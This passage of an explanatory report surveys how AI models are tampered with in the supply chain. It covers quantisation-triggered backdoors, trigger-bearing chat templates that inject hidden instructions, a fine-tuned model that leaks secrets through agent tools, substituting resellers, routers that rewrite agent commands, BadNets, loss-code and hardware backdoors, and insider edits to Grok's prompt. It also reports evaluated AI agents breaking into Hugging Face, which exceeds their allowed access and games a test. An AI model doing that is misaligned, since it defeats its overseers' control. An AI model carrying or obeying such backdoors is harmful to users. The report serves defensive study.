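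Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models without a publisher and blocks their deployment. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but warns that anyone who fetches models by name alone is still at risk. It advises developers to request a specific version of a model by its commit identifier, or to keep their own checked copy. A recreated repository would not contain the requested version, so the download should fail instead of returning the attacker's file.

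The uploaded models in these tests were built to attack the computer that loaded them, so they did not need to answer questions convincingly. An attacker could deliver altered weights the same way, which would be harder to notice because the model would load and respond as usual.

### Models that misbehave only after quantisation

Rounding destroyed the edits that Tanveer tested, but those edits were not designed to survive it. An attacker who plans for rounding can build a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once someone quantises it to make a smaller copy.

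The attack works because rounding maps many different weights to the same stored value. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. In general, if they are s apart, every weight between q − s/2 and q + s/2 becomes the stored value q. The attacker can move a weight anywhere in that range without changing the quantised model.

Suppose a neuron makes a model write insecure code whenever its output is above zero. It receives four inputs, each equal to 1, multiplies them all by the same weight, and subtracts a threshold of 1.1 from the total. The attacker first trains the model to misbehave, then lowers the weights until the neuron's output is no longer above zero, but keeps them high enough to round to 0.3. When the weights are later rounded and the threshold stays at full precision, the output becomes 4 × 0.3 − 1.1 = 0.1, and the model writes insecure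 code again.

| Version of the model | Each weight | Total | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| After malicious training | 0.32 | 1.28 | 0.18 |
| As published, at full precision | 0.26 | 1.04 | 0 |
| After quantisation | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.10 |

A customer who tests the published model finds nothing wrong. Quantising it raises each of the four weights by only 0.04, but together these changes switch the neuron back on. In a real model, the attacker uses training to make such adjustments across very many weights.

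Researchers first built these attacks for image classifiers. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated one of them, comparing a model that had an ordinary backdoor with one whose backdoor was meant to work only after quantisation. At full precision, both models were about 83% accurate on ordinary images. After quantisation to 8 bits, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time in both models. That attack required a trigger in the image. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) notes that in language models, quantisation alone can bring out the harmful behaviour, with no special phrase in the prompt.

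GGUF was a harder target. Its most popular methods, called k-quants, don't use a fixed gap between values. They divide the weights into small groups and search for the scale s and offset m that make the rounding error in each group as small as possible. If xᵢ is an original weight, Qᵢ the whole number stored in its place and wᵢ its importance, the method looks for a low value of

Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − (Qᵢs + m))²

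Changing one weight can alter s and m for all its neighbours, so the attacker cannot calculate exactly how far each weight may move. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found that an estimate was good enough. They let each weight move only towards its quantised value, and froze the weights that most affect the scales. Some weights may not round as planned, but enough do for the misbehaviour to return.

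They tested the attack on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, with three aims. The results below are for a common 4-bit format, and each row describes a separately trained model.

| Measure | Original, full precision | Tampered, full precision | Tampered, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code samples with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary requests that the model refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
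| Answers that mentioned a chosen brand | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

At full precision, the model in the first row wrote safer code than the original, which might encourage people to choose it. General tests also showed little sign of the tampering after quantisation. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 65.7% to 64.6%. In another experiment, with four smaller models that normally refuse harmful requests, the 4-bit copies complied with 75% to 94% of such requests, compared with at most 15% at full precision.

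One tampered model could also target nine GGUF formats at once, although the effect was weaker in some. A version designed to write insecure code still did so under two quantisation methods outside GGUF, HQQ and GPTQ, but the brand name appeared in little more than 1% of answers. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing how the victim will convert the model. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) says an insider at a vendor or integrator would know this in advance.

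The converter in these experiments is honest and unknowingly activates something the publisher planted, but a dishonest converter can tamper with a model that starts with clean weights. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes attacks in which a compromised quantisation tool controls whether weights are rounded up or down. Such a tool might store a weight of 0.26 as 0.2 instead of 0.3, and make similar choices across the model until its behaviour changes.

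Anyone who quantises a model after approving it can miss both attacks, so the security tests need to cover the file that will run. Egashira and colleagues also tried adding a little random noise to the weights before quantisation, to disturb their carefully chosen values. This restored code security to its original level, but the suitable amount of noise was about ten times larger for one model than for another, and too much made the models worse. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes a repair that uses the full-precision model as a guide, since its behaviour is still harmless. This repair isn't possible for someone who downloads only a converted file, because it requires both versions.

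### Chat templates and computation graphs

A broker can also leave the weights alone and change the chat template that accompanies them. Fogel and colleagues describe the altered template with a simple rule. Let T(m) be the text that the original template produces from a conversation m, and let p be a hidden instruction. The altered template gives

T′(m) = p + T(m) if the user's latest message contains the trigger, and T(m) otherwise.

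When the trigger is present, p appears where the operator's instructions normally go, and models learn to treat those instructions as authoritative. Otherwise the model receives the same text as before, so its behaviour cannot change. *BadTemplate* (2026) uses the same idea to make models misclassify text.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 500 factual questions in each condition. When the trigger was the phrase "please answer precisely", average accuracy fell from about 90% to 15%. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model replied that he should be a doctor instead of a priest. With a different hidden instruction, the models included a link chosen by the attacker about 90% of the time when the link was visible and 67% when it was encoded. Results barely changed across four programs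 for running models, because each gives the model the same altered text.

The same method can control an agent's actions. In one demonstration, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials with the trigger, then completed the purchase normally. In another, a coding agent added a malicious script to a website when the developer asked it to make the site "production ready". Neither agent did anything unusual in the few trials without the trigger.

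Larger tests gave less uniform results. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the attack succeeded 69% of the time with gpt-oss-20b, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B often focused on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning, so they don't take the low figure as a sign of safety. Defences that filter documents and web pages made almost no difference because the hidden instruction never passes through the filters. One defence, tested on a different set of tasks, reduced the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36% but stopped the agent from completing any of its legitimate tasks.

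Unlike weights, a template is readable text, so a user can compare it line by line with the developer's version and see the added instruction. But many companies customise templates for good reasons, so a difference alone does not prove tampering. Fogel and colleagues suggest scanning for templates that check a user's message for particular words and then insert instructions. They acknowledge that an attacker who expects such a scan could disguise the code.

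A converter may also have to rebuild the computation graph to suit another program or chip, and in doing so could add a hidden branch of the kind Childress and colleagues describe. Egashira and colleagues list added network modules and tampered compilers among the known ways to insert backdoors. Someone who compares only the weights of the original and the copy could miss the branch. Such a branch can set the output directly, whereas a template can only add instructions that the model may not follow.

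### Models that are safe to load but not to run

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for known malware and for code that would run when someone loads a model. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with altered templates and recorded the completed scan of one, which raised no warning. The scanners treated the template as ordinary configuration text. Before publishing, the researchers reported this to Hugging Face and to the developer of LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers, but neither committed to a fix.

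Altered weights are even further from what these scanners examine. Some older model formats could contain programs that ran when the model was loaded, and attackers used them to spread malware. The safetensors format removes that risk by storing only numbers. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), of the security company JFrog, show why a model in this format can still be dangerous. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to check whether it had a tool for running commands. If it did, the model used the tool once, at the start of the conversation, to send out a secret stored in its working environment, then answered the user normally.

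The file contained no malicious program for a scanner to find. The model wrote the command itself, and the agent software ran it like any other. Testing the model as an ordinary chatbot would not reveal the behaviour either, because the model would have no tool to use. The leak also worked inside a sandbox (an isolated environment) that blocked almost all network traffic, because it used a basic network service that sandboxes usually leave open. Instructions forbidding the behaviour failed in all 20 trials.

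Haryati and Zychlinski ran these tests in a laboratory, with their own model and planted secrets, so their results don't show how common such models are. The attack also requires an agent that runs commands without asking for approval and can access a secret. Restricting the remaining network service stopped the leak and left a record of the attempt.

### Resellers that serve a different model

Someone who buys access through a reseller never receives a file to examine. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in places where the developer does not offer it, without disclosing where they send the requests. They searched the code published with research papers and found 17 such services used in 187 papers. Individuals with no clear public identity ran 15 of them, and four had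 closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services in detail, with eight models on each. They used a fingerprinting method that identifies a model from its answers to selected questions. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 (45.83%) failed the check, and another three gave answers unusually far from those of the official version. When the researchers tried the method on models they ran themselves, it wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions.

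Of the 11 failures, four matched small open models, such as a 9-billion-parameter version of GLM-4 sold as GPT-5. In two, a model that does not reason at length replaced DeepSeek's reasoning model. The other five matched a larger or different version from the same family. One service charged more than seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its answers matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Saving money plausibly explains the cheaper substitutes but does not obviously explain the rest.

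Even some of the clearer matches are puzzling. The two services whose "GPT-5" resembled GLM-4 scored only 2 to 8 points below the official model on a difficult mathematics test, a much smaller gap than one would expect from a 9-billion-parameter model. The fingerprint may have been wrong, or the services may have switched between models. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of substitution, not proof, and make no claim about the sellers' intentions.

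A reseller can also provide the right model in a degraded form. All three services passed the fingerprint check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the model answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through them, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect the services reduced how much the model could reason, which would lower their costs. Higher prices did not predict better accuracy.

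These findings are evidence of possible fraud, but not of anyone trying to control what users see. A reseller who wants to save money has to cut costs on a large share of requests, so repeated testing has a good chance of revealing the change. Someone who wants to influence particular answers would be harder to detect this way, because they can pass nearly everything else through untouched and pay the full cost of the real model. Substitution can still affect safety when nobody intends it to. In one test of a technique for getting around refusals, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmful answers and the resold versions about 0.67, so a safety researcher using a reseller would have underestimated how vulnerable the official model was.

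### Routers that rewrite commands

An API router lets a user reach several model providers through one account. It checks the user's credentials, chooses a provider, forwards the request and passes back the reply. Encryption protects the connection on each side of the router but not the data inside it, so the router holds every prompt, reply and tool command in readable form, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) notes that an altered reply to a coding agent may contain file edits, commands or changes to the software packages that a project uses.

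Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for this kind of tampering in 428 routers. They bought access to 28 through online shops, including the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They then ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment and planted passwords and a cryptocurrency key for dishonest operators to find. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a blog post on the full study, gives the results for the two groups:

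| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into a tool command | 1 | 8 |
| Hid this behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took money with the planted cryptocurrency key | 0 | 1 |

The nine routers in the first row, about 2% of the sample, replaced a command or software package with one that the attacker controlled. This is direct evidence of tampering to control what a user's computer does. The stolen credentials are a breach of confidentiality rather than tampering of this kind.

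Both routers with triggers would have passed a quick test. One began tampering only after the first 50 requests. The other altered commands only when the project was written in the programming languages Rust or Go and the agent was running commands without asking for approval. Other routers may have had triggers that the researchers never activated, so the count of nine is a minimum for this sample. The 2% figure does not apply to routers in general, because most of the tested routers came from Chinese-language markets and communities and the study excluded routers that companies run privately.

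An honest router can also send traffic to a dishonest one. Resellers often buy access from other resellers, and the user sees only the first one. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected routers as decoys and found that other operators soon began sending their customers' traffic through them. The decoys handled 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so a malicious operator could simply have altered a command and the agent would have run it.

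The researchers also passed altered commands to four agent programs, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None checked whether the command matched what the model had written, and according to Crosley no major provider signed its commands to make such a check possible. A user can restrict an agent to approved websites and software packages. In the researchers' simulated tests, this blocked every basic attack while wrongly stopping 1% of harmless commands. It blocked no attacks when the attacker knew about the restriction and placed the malicious code on an approved site.

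## Platforms that train, store and run models

Companies that train, store or run models for other people have even more control than a router does. A training service returns a model to a customer who did not see the training. A model hub decides which file each visitor downloads, and a hosting service sends customers only the model's answers.

A platform's operator, one of its employees, or an outsider who breaks in could abuse this control. They might make the same change to a model, but they face different obstacles. The operator owns the logs and can withhold any record of the change. An employee acting alone has only the permissions that come with the job, and colleagues may notice what they do. An outsider who steals an administrator's credentials can do whatever that administrator can, but the break-in may leave traces, and the operator has a strong incentive to look for them.

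### Outsourced training

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who sends training data and a network architecture to a training service. The service returns a set of weights, Θ′. The customer has kept back some test images, D, and accepts the model if

A(F_Θ′, D) ≥ a*

where F_Θ′ is the network with the returned weights, A is its accuracy and a* is the lowest accuracy the customer will accept. A backdoored model passes if its clean accuracy is high enough.

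The dishonest trainer copies some of the training images, adds a trigger to the copies, changes their labels and trains the model on the originals and copies together. The customer chose the architecture, so the trainer can't add a separate part to detect the trigger. Training finds weights that let the same network classify ordinary images and respond to the trigger. In the digit test mentioned earlier, the model learned to label each triggered digit as the next one up, so a three became a four.

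Gu and colleagues then used 8,612 photographs from US roads to train a network to find traffic signs and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign. The backdoor was meant to make the network classify stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs.

| Trigger | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Triggered stop signs labelled as speed limits |
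|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | n/a |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A single photograph shows that the backdoor can work on a real sign, but not how reliably.

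The averages in the table hide some of the damage. With the bomb as the trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who compared the accuracy for each type of sign with that of an untampered model would probably have noticed the drop. But people often outsource training because they can't afford to do it themselves, so they may have no untampered model for comparison.

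The researchers next tested whether a backdoor survives transfer learning, in which someone adapts a trained model to a new task. They took a US model that gave triggered signs a random wrong label and retrained its final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs, leaving the earlier layers, which pick out shapes and colours, unchanged. People often adapt image models this way because it needs much less data and computing power.

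| Swedish model built from | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored model, trigger neurons strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored model, trigger neurons strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The backdoor survived in a weaker form. The original US model labelled only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly, while the Swedish model labelled 61.6% correctly. The neurons that responded to the trigger were in a layer that the retraining did not change, so they still became active when the sticker appeared. The new final layers had not been trained to respond to that signal, so it only made their labels less accurate.

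An attacker could strengthen the signal before publishing the US model by multiplying the weights leading into those neurons. The 25% fall in accuracy reported in the paper's summary matches the difference between the honest model and the version with those weights multiplied by 20. That version was also 4.4 percentage points less accurate on ordinary signs. The unstrengthened version would attract less suspicion because it was more accurate on ordinary Swedish signs than the model built from honest weights.

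Gu and colleagues let their attacker change anything about the training and even write the weights by hand, as in the edits described earlier. Cryptographers have shown that a malicious trainer could in theory plant a backdoor that no efficient test would find. An employee of the training service might succeed with much less access. *Deep Learning Backdoors*, a 2020 survey by Li, Ma and colleagues, describes an attack on face recognition that added only five poisoned images to a training set of 600,000. The trigger was one particular face. With a more general trigger, such as a pair of glasses, the attacker needed about 50 images.

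### A backdoor in the loss code

An attacker may not need to see the training data. During training, a program repeatedly calculates a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov designed an attack that changes the code for this calculation. Li and colleagues explain that the attacker adds the altered code to a software library and waits for someone else to train a model with it.

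The altered code makes its own poisoned examples as the training data passes through. It copies some of the victim's examples, adds the trigger, gives them the attacker's chosen label, and calculates a second loss for them. It then combines the two:

L = αL_main + βL_backdoor

Suppose the loss is 0.40 on the real task and 2.00 on the poisoned copies. With a weight of α = 0.8 on the first and β = 0.2 on the second, the combined loss is 0.72. The combined number doesn't show that part of it comes from a second task. The training program reduces it as usual, and the model learns the backdoor alongside its real task.

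If β is too large relative to α, the model gets worse at its real task and the victim may investigate, but if it is too small, the model may never learn the trigger. The attacker never sees the training run, so they can't adjust these values by trial and error. The code instead uses an existing optimisation method to balance the two losses automatically.

Anyone who inspects the training data will find nothing wrong, because the poisoned copies exist only briefly in the computer's memory. The evidence is in the code, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argued that people could easily miss it, since popular training libraries contain many different loss calculations and often lack tests of whether these calculations are correct. A test that only checks whether the model learns its main task would pass.

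This attack suits an employee who maintains a training platform's software but has no permission to open customers' data. One altered library could affect every customer who uses it. The employee would have to get the change past code reviewers, and the altered version might stay in the company's records for years. The extra calculations should also slow training, although a customer who has never run the same job elsewhere would have trouble noticing. Companies that train models on their own machines face the same risk if they install the altered library.

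### What a model hub can rewrite

A model hub stores models that other people have trained. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and many repositories offer little cryptographic evidence of how a model has changed, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026).

The operator of a hub can rewrite a model's weights, chat template, tokenizer and description page, and can replace the digest displayed beside the file. A dishonest operator could also send an altered model to one company and the original to everyone else, which would make the change much harder for other users to discover.

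Requesting a specific version by its commit identifier, as Unit 42 recommended, protects users less against the hub than against an outsider, because the hub supplies the file. To detect a change made by the hub, users would also need a digest directly from the publisher. The hub would also risk discovery, since anyone who had kept an earlier copy could compare it with the new file.

An employee or outsider who wants to change a stored model needs write access to its files. Programs often get this access with a token, a secret code used in place of a password. A token with broad permissions may let its holder change many models, and if several people share it, the logs may not show which of them made a change. After an earlier case of unauthorised access, Hugging Face removed tokens that belonged to whole organisations so that it could better trace activity. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals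 "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that the company also planned to retire its older read and write tokens once its newer ones, which have narrower permissions, could do everything the old ones did.

Some automated services need similar access. A service that converts models to another format, for example, has to read the original file and write a new one. Anyone who controls that service can tamper with its output, and users may trust the result because it comes from the platform. These services also process files uploaded by strangers, so an outsider might be able to compromise one by uploading a malicious file.

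### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the automated service that processes uploaded data. This let the agents run code on one of the company's machines. They then took control of the machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal computer clusters.

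Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, before it knew which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) connected the intrusion to its own model evaluation and said it was investigating with outside advisers. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes a later reconstruction by Hugging Face that covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to cheat on a test by stealing the solutions, which they had guessed might be on the site.

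The intruders gained extensive control over at least part of the platform. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), they used a shared credential that belonged to "system:masters", the group with full administrator rights in Kubernetes, which manages clusters of computers. Someone with these rights can change anything the cluster is running. But none of these accounts establishes whether these rights also let the intruders change the models stored on the hub.

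Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models, datasets or hosted applications, and it verified that its published software was clean. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach adds that the company found no unauthorised commits and no database writes from the machines it examined, but notes that this doesn't prove the intruders lacked write access. The July disclosure didn't mention private models, and Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

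The agents had little reason to change a model if they were looking for test answers. The lack of tampering is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if someone with the same access wanted to plant a backdoor. The attack came from outside, but an employee with the same credential would have had the same powers without breaking in.

### Changes that leave the stored file intact

A hosting service can change how a model behaves by editing the copy of the weights in the server's memory, leaving the file on disk unchanged. Li and colleagues describe a "live trojan" attack by Costales and colleagues that does this while the model is running. The attacker works out in advance which weights most influence the intended backdoor, calculates new values for them, and uses malware to write the new values into memory.

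Restarting the server would remove the backdoor by reloading the clean weights from the stored file, unless the malicious software was still there to repeat the change. An outsider first has to get this software onto the machine, but the host's own administrators may already have the access they need.

Someone can also leave the weights in memory alone and alter the software around them. You, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionHijack*, did this to image generators by replacing the function that supplies random numbers. These generators, called diffusion models, begin with an image of random noise and remove the noise in steps until a picture emerges. With a common setting that adds no further randomness along the way, the result depends only on the starting noise z and the user's prompt c:

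image = f(z, c)

An image generator normally starts from different random noise, z, each time, so the same prompt produces a variety of pictures. If an attacker always supplies the same z, the same prompt always produces the same picture. An attacker who can guess a prompt can therefore try different noise in advance, choose a picture, and make the user's software produce it. If the generator adds more noise at later steps, the attacker can control that too by fixing the seed, or starting point, of the random number generator.

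You and colleagues tested this on three versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, with 100 trials for each setup. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means two images are identical. Images from the attacked software scored 1.00 every time, while those from the ordinary software scored about 0.18 for the two older versions and 0.40 for the newest.

These results are not very surprising, because the same noise and prompt should give the same image. The attacker has much less control when they don't know the prompt. In that case, at the usual settings, fixing the noise gave a similarity of only 0.22, compared with 0.11 for random noise. According to the paper's summary, the attack works independently of the user's prompt, but only the weaker effect does.

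The researchers also describe the attack as "inherently undetectable". It can get past checks of the weights because the weights never change, and the attacker can choose noise that produces a picture able to pass an automatic safety filter. In their tests, 98% to 100% of the images evaded the filter. But a user who asked for several pictures with the same prompt would get identical copies, and a check of the installed software could find the altered function.

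As a defence, You et al. supplied noise from a quantum random number generator, which bypassed the altered function and brought the similarity back to normal. This defence would not stop an attacker who could also change the code that receives the new noise. The attack requires malicious code in the software that runs the model, and anyone who can install that code may have other ways to change the output. The researchers ran the attack on a single workstation. They suggest, but did not test, that a similar attack could affect the random selection of words in a language model.

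### From a flipped bit to control of the machine

The GPUHammer attack described earlier damaged a model so badly that any accuracy test would reveal it. NVIDIA advised turning on error correction, which detects and repairs flipped bits in memory. In 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto bypassed it with an attack called GPUThor. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) reports that GPUThor works on four of NVIDIA's workstation cards.

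In GPUThor, an ordinary program with no special privileges gains administrator control of the computer. An attacker with that control no longer has to rely on flipping individual bits and could edit the weights in memory as deliberately as the host's own staff. On a platform where customers share hardware, one customer might therefore be able to gain the operator's powers over another customer's model.

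A hosting company would probably notice the effects of the attack, although it might assume that the hardware had failed. On one card with error correction turned on, the attack forced the GPU to reset about every two hours, which stopped every program running on it. The card reported itself as faulty within a day.

Another team, from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech, gained read and write access to both GPU memory and the computer's main memory. Sims notes in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack outside research. The researchers suggested turning on the IOMMU, a hardware feature that restricts which parts of memory a device can access. Both teams worked with workstation or consumer cards. Large hosts mostly use data-centre processors with a different type of memory, so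 the results may not apply to them.

### Tampering through server hardware

The companies that design and make chips are also part of the supply chain. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an attack developed at the universities of Tennessee and Florida that divides a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it. The attacker edits at most three neurons so that they give unusually high values when the trigger appears. The model itself still answers correctly, but a hidden circuit in the chip detects those values and activates a second circuit that changes the answer.

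The simplest version of the attack succeeded on every triggered image when the altered model ran on the altered chip. On an ordinary chip, the same model misclassified fewer than 1% of triggered images. Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detector, found nothing because the attack doesn't work without the altered chip. Testing the model on the hardware that will run it could therefore matter as much as testing the file. The attacker has to tamper with both the model and the chip, which is much harder than editing a checkpoint.

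An attacker can also use hardware that is already in the server. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium reported on changing models through the machines that run them. In one demonstration, described by Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, the company remotely changed a model's weights so that the model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

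Eclypsium's attack generally requires access to a network connected to one of two small computers inside the server. The data processing unit (DPU) handles tasks such as networking, and the baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators manage the server remotely, even when it is switched off. Through a DPU, an attacker could read and change the server's memory in less than a minute, but only after some security protections were disabled.

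NVIDIA, whose equipment Eclypsium used, responded that the industry already knew about such attacks and that strong memory protections could block them. Eclypsium agreed that the outcome depends on how a company sets up its protections. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes a hypothetical example from the report, in which a subtle change could make a coding model choose unsafe software packages. The press accounts don't say how often the demonstrated attacks worked or whether they affected the models' other answers.

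The attacks on platforms vary widely in the access they need, and researchers have shown most of them only in their own tests:

| Attack | Access needed | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training, as in BadNets | Control of the training job | Laboratory tests and one photograph of a real sign |
| Altered loss code | Write access to a training library, but not to the data | Research |
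| Weights changed in memory | Write access to the running program's memory | Research |
| Replaced random numbers | Ability to install code where the model runs | One workstation |
| GPUThor | An ordinary program on a vulnerable GPU | Laboratory tests on workstation cards |
| HAMLOCK | Control of both the model and the chip design | Laboratory tests |
| Changes through a DPU or BMC | Network access to the device, with some protections off | Demonstrations by Eclypsium |

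Most of these attacks would be easier for a platform's operator or staff, who may already have the access they need. GPUThor is the clearest exception because it starts without any privileges. Trusted hardware is meant to protect a running model even from the host's administrators, but it has also had failures.

An outsider may also be able to get the access that Eclypsium assumed. In an earlier talk, *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Lyakhov, one of the company's researchers, showed how to bypass the startup protections of an NVIDIA DPU and attack the server's memory from it. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own security team found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC software used in data centres and built nine working attacks.

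Many of these controllers are also poorly protected. In August 2026 the security researcher HD Moore disclosed 123 vulnerabilities across eight manufacturers. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that about 51,000 management devices answered an internet-wide scan, and nearly half of them gave out a password hash that an attacker could try to crack. An attacker could use the newly disclosed flaws to get into about a third of the BMCs on companies' internal networks without cracking a password. These figures cover servers of all kinds, so they don't show how many AI hosts are vulnerable, but some of the exposed controllers managed machines with a million dollars' worth of GPUs.

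## Employees and software agents with production access

An employee who deploys models may already have production access, which is permission to change the systems that serve live users. Someone with that access doesn't need to attack a server's memory or its management hardware. The two best-documented cases of a company blaming its own staff for tampering with its AI involve ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and xAI, the American developer of the chatbot Grok.

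### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had badly damaged ByteDance's work on a large language model. Chen reports in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* that the company confirmed it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with a training task. It said other claims were exaggerated, including that the disruption involved more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of US dollars.

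In an internal disciplinary notice in November, ByteDance identified the intern by his surname, Tian, and alleged that he had altered code to disrupt a research project's model training because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. The company said this wasted significant resources. It reported Tian to his university and to two Chinese alliances concerned with professional ethics.

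Tian repeatedly denied any wrongdoing, according to an unnamed source quoted by the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily. ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan (about US$1.1 million) and a public apology. A district court in Beijing agreed to hear the case, which doesn't support either side's account. The claim is far smaller than the rumoured losses. That fits the company's denial, but a company might also claim less than it lost from someone who couldn't pay the full amount.

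ByteDance alleged sabotage of a training project, not a hidden change to a product. If the allegations are true, an intern had enough access to disrupt work that other people depended on.

### Three changes to Grok

In February 2025, shortly after Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, a user of the social network X asked Grok to print the instructions it followed when deciding who spread the most disinformation there. One of them, a line in Grok's system prompt, was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

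Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had recently joined from OpenAI. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the employee thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone for confirmation. According to eWeek, he also said code reviewers had missed it, so it is unclear whether a reviewer approved the line without noticing the problem or never looked at it. Babuschkin said Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

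He took this as a sign that the system was working, because xAI let users see its prompts. Users found the line only because one of them asked the right question, and a change to the weights would not have appeared in the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in April Grok still avoided the criticism of Musk and Trump it had made earlier, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also steering Grok by other means, such as fine-tuning. That is possible, but the difference is weak evidence of a deliberate adjustment, because Grok's answers also draw on material that changes from week to week.

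Someone made the second change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, editing the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions, including questions about a baseball player's salary and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. Journalists at CNBC reproduced the behaviour.

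xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that the "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

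xAI's statement left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the incident. It did not name the person who made the change, give the change's exact wording or explain how it got past review, as VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* points out. The company also did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Grok produced a reply blaming a "rogue employee", but a chatbot has no independent knowledge of its developer's investigation.

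The missing explanation matters because "circumvented" could describe several failures. Someone might have edited the live prompt directly, switched off the review requirement, or persuaded a colleague to approve the change without reading it. Extra reviewers would help with an unread approval but would not stop a direct edit.

The full effect of the May edit is also unclear. On 15 May, Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect of an instruction Grok had reportedly received to distrust mainstream accounts. By 19 May, xAI had not clarified whether the unauthorised edit was connected to the Holocaust remarks, but a group of US senators later wrote that the company had attributed the remarks to the edit.

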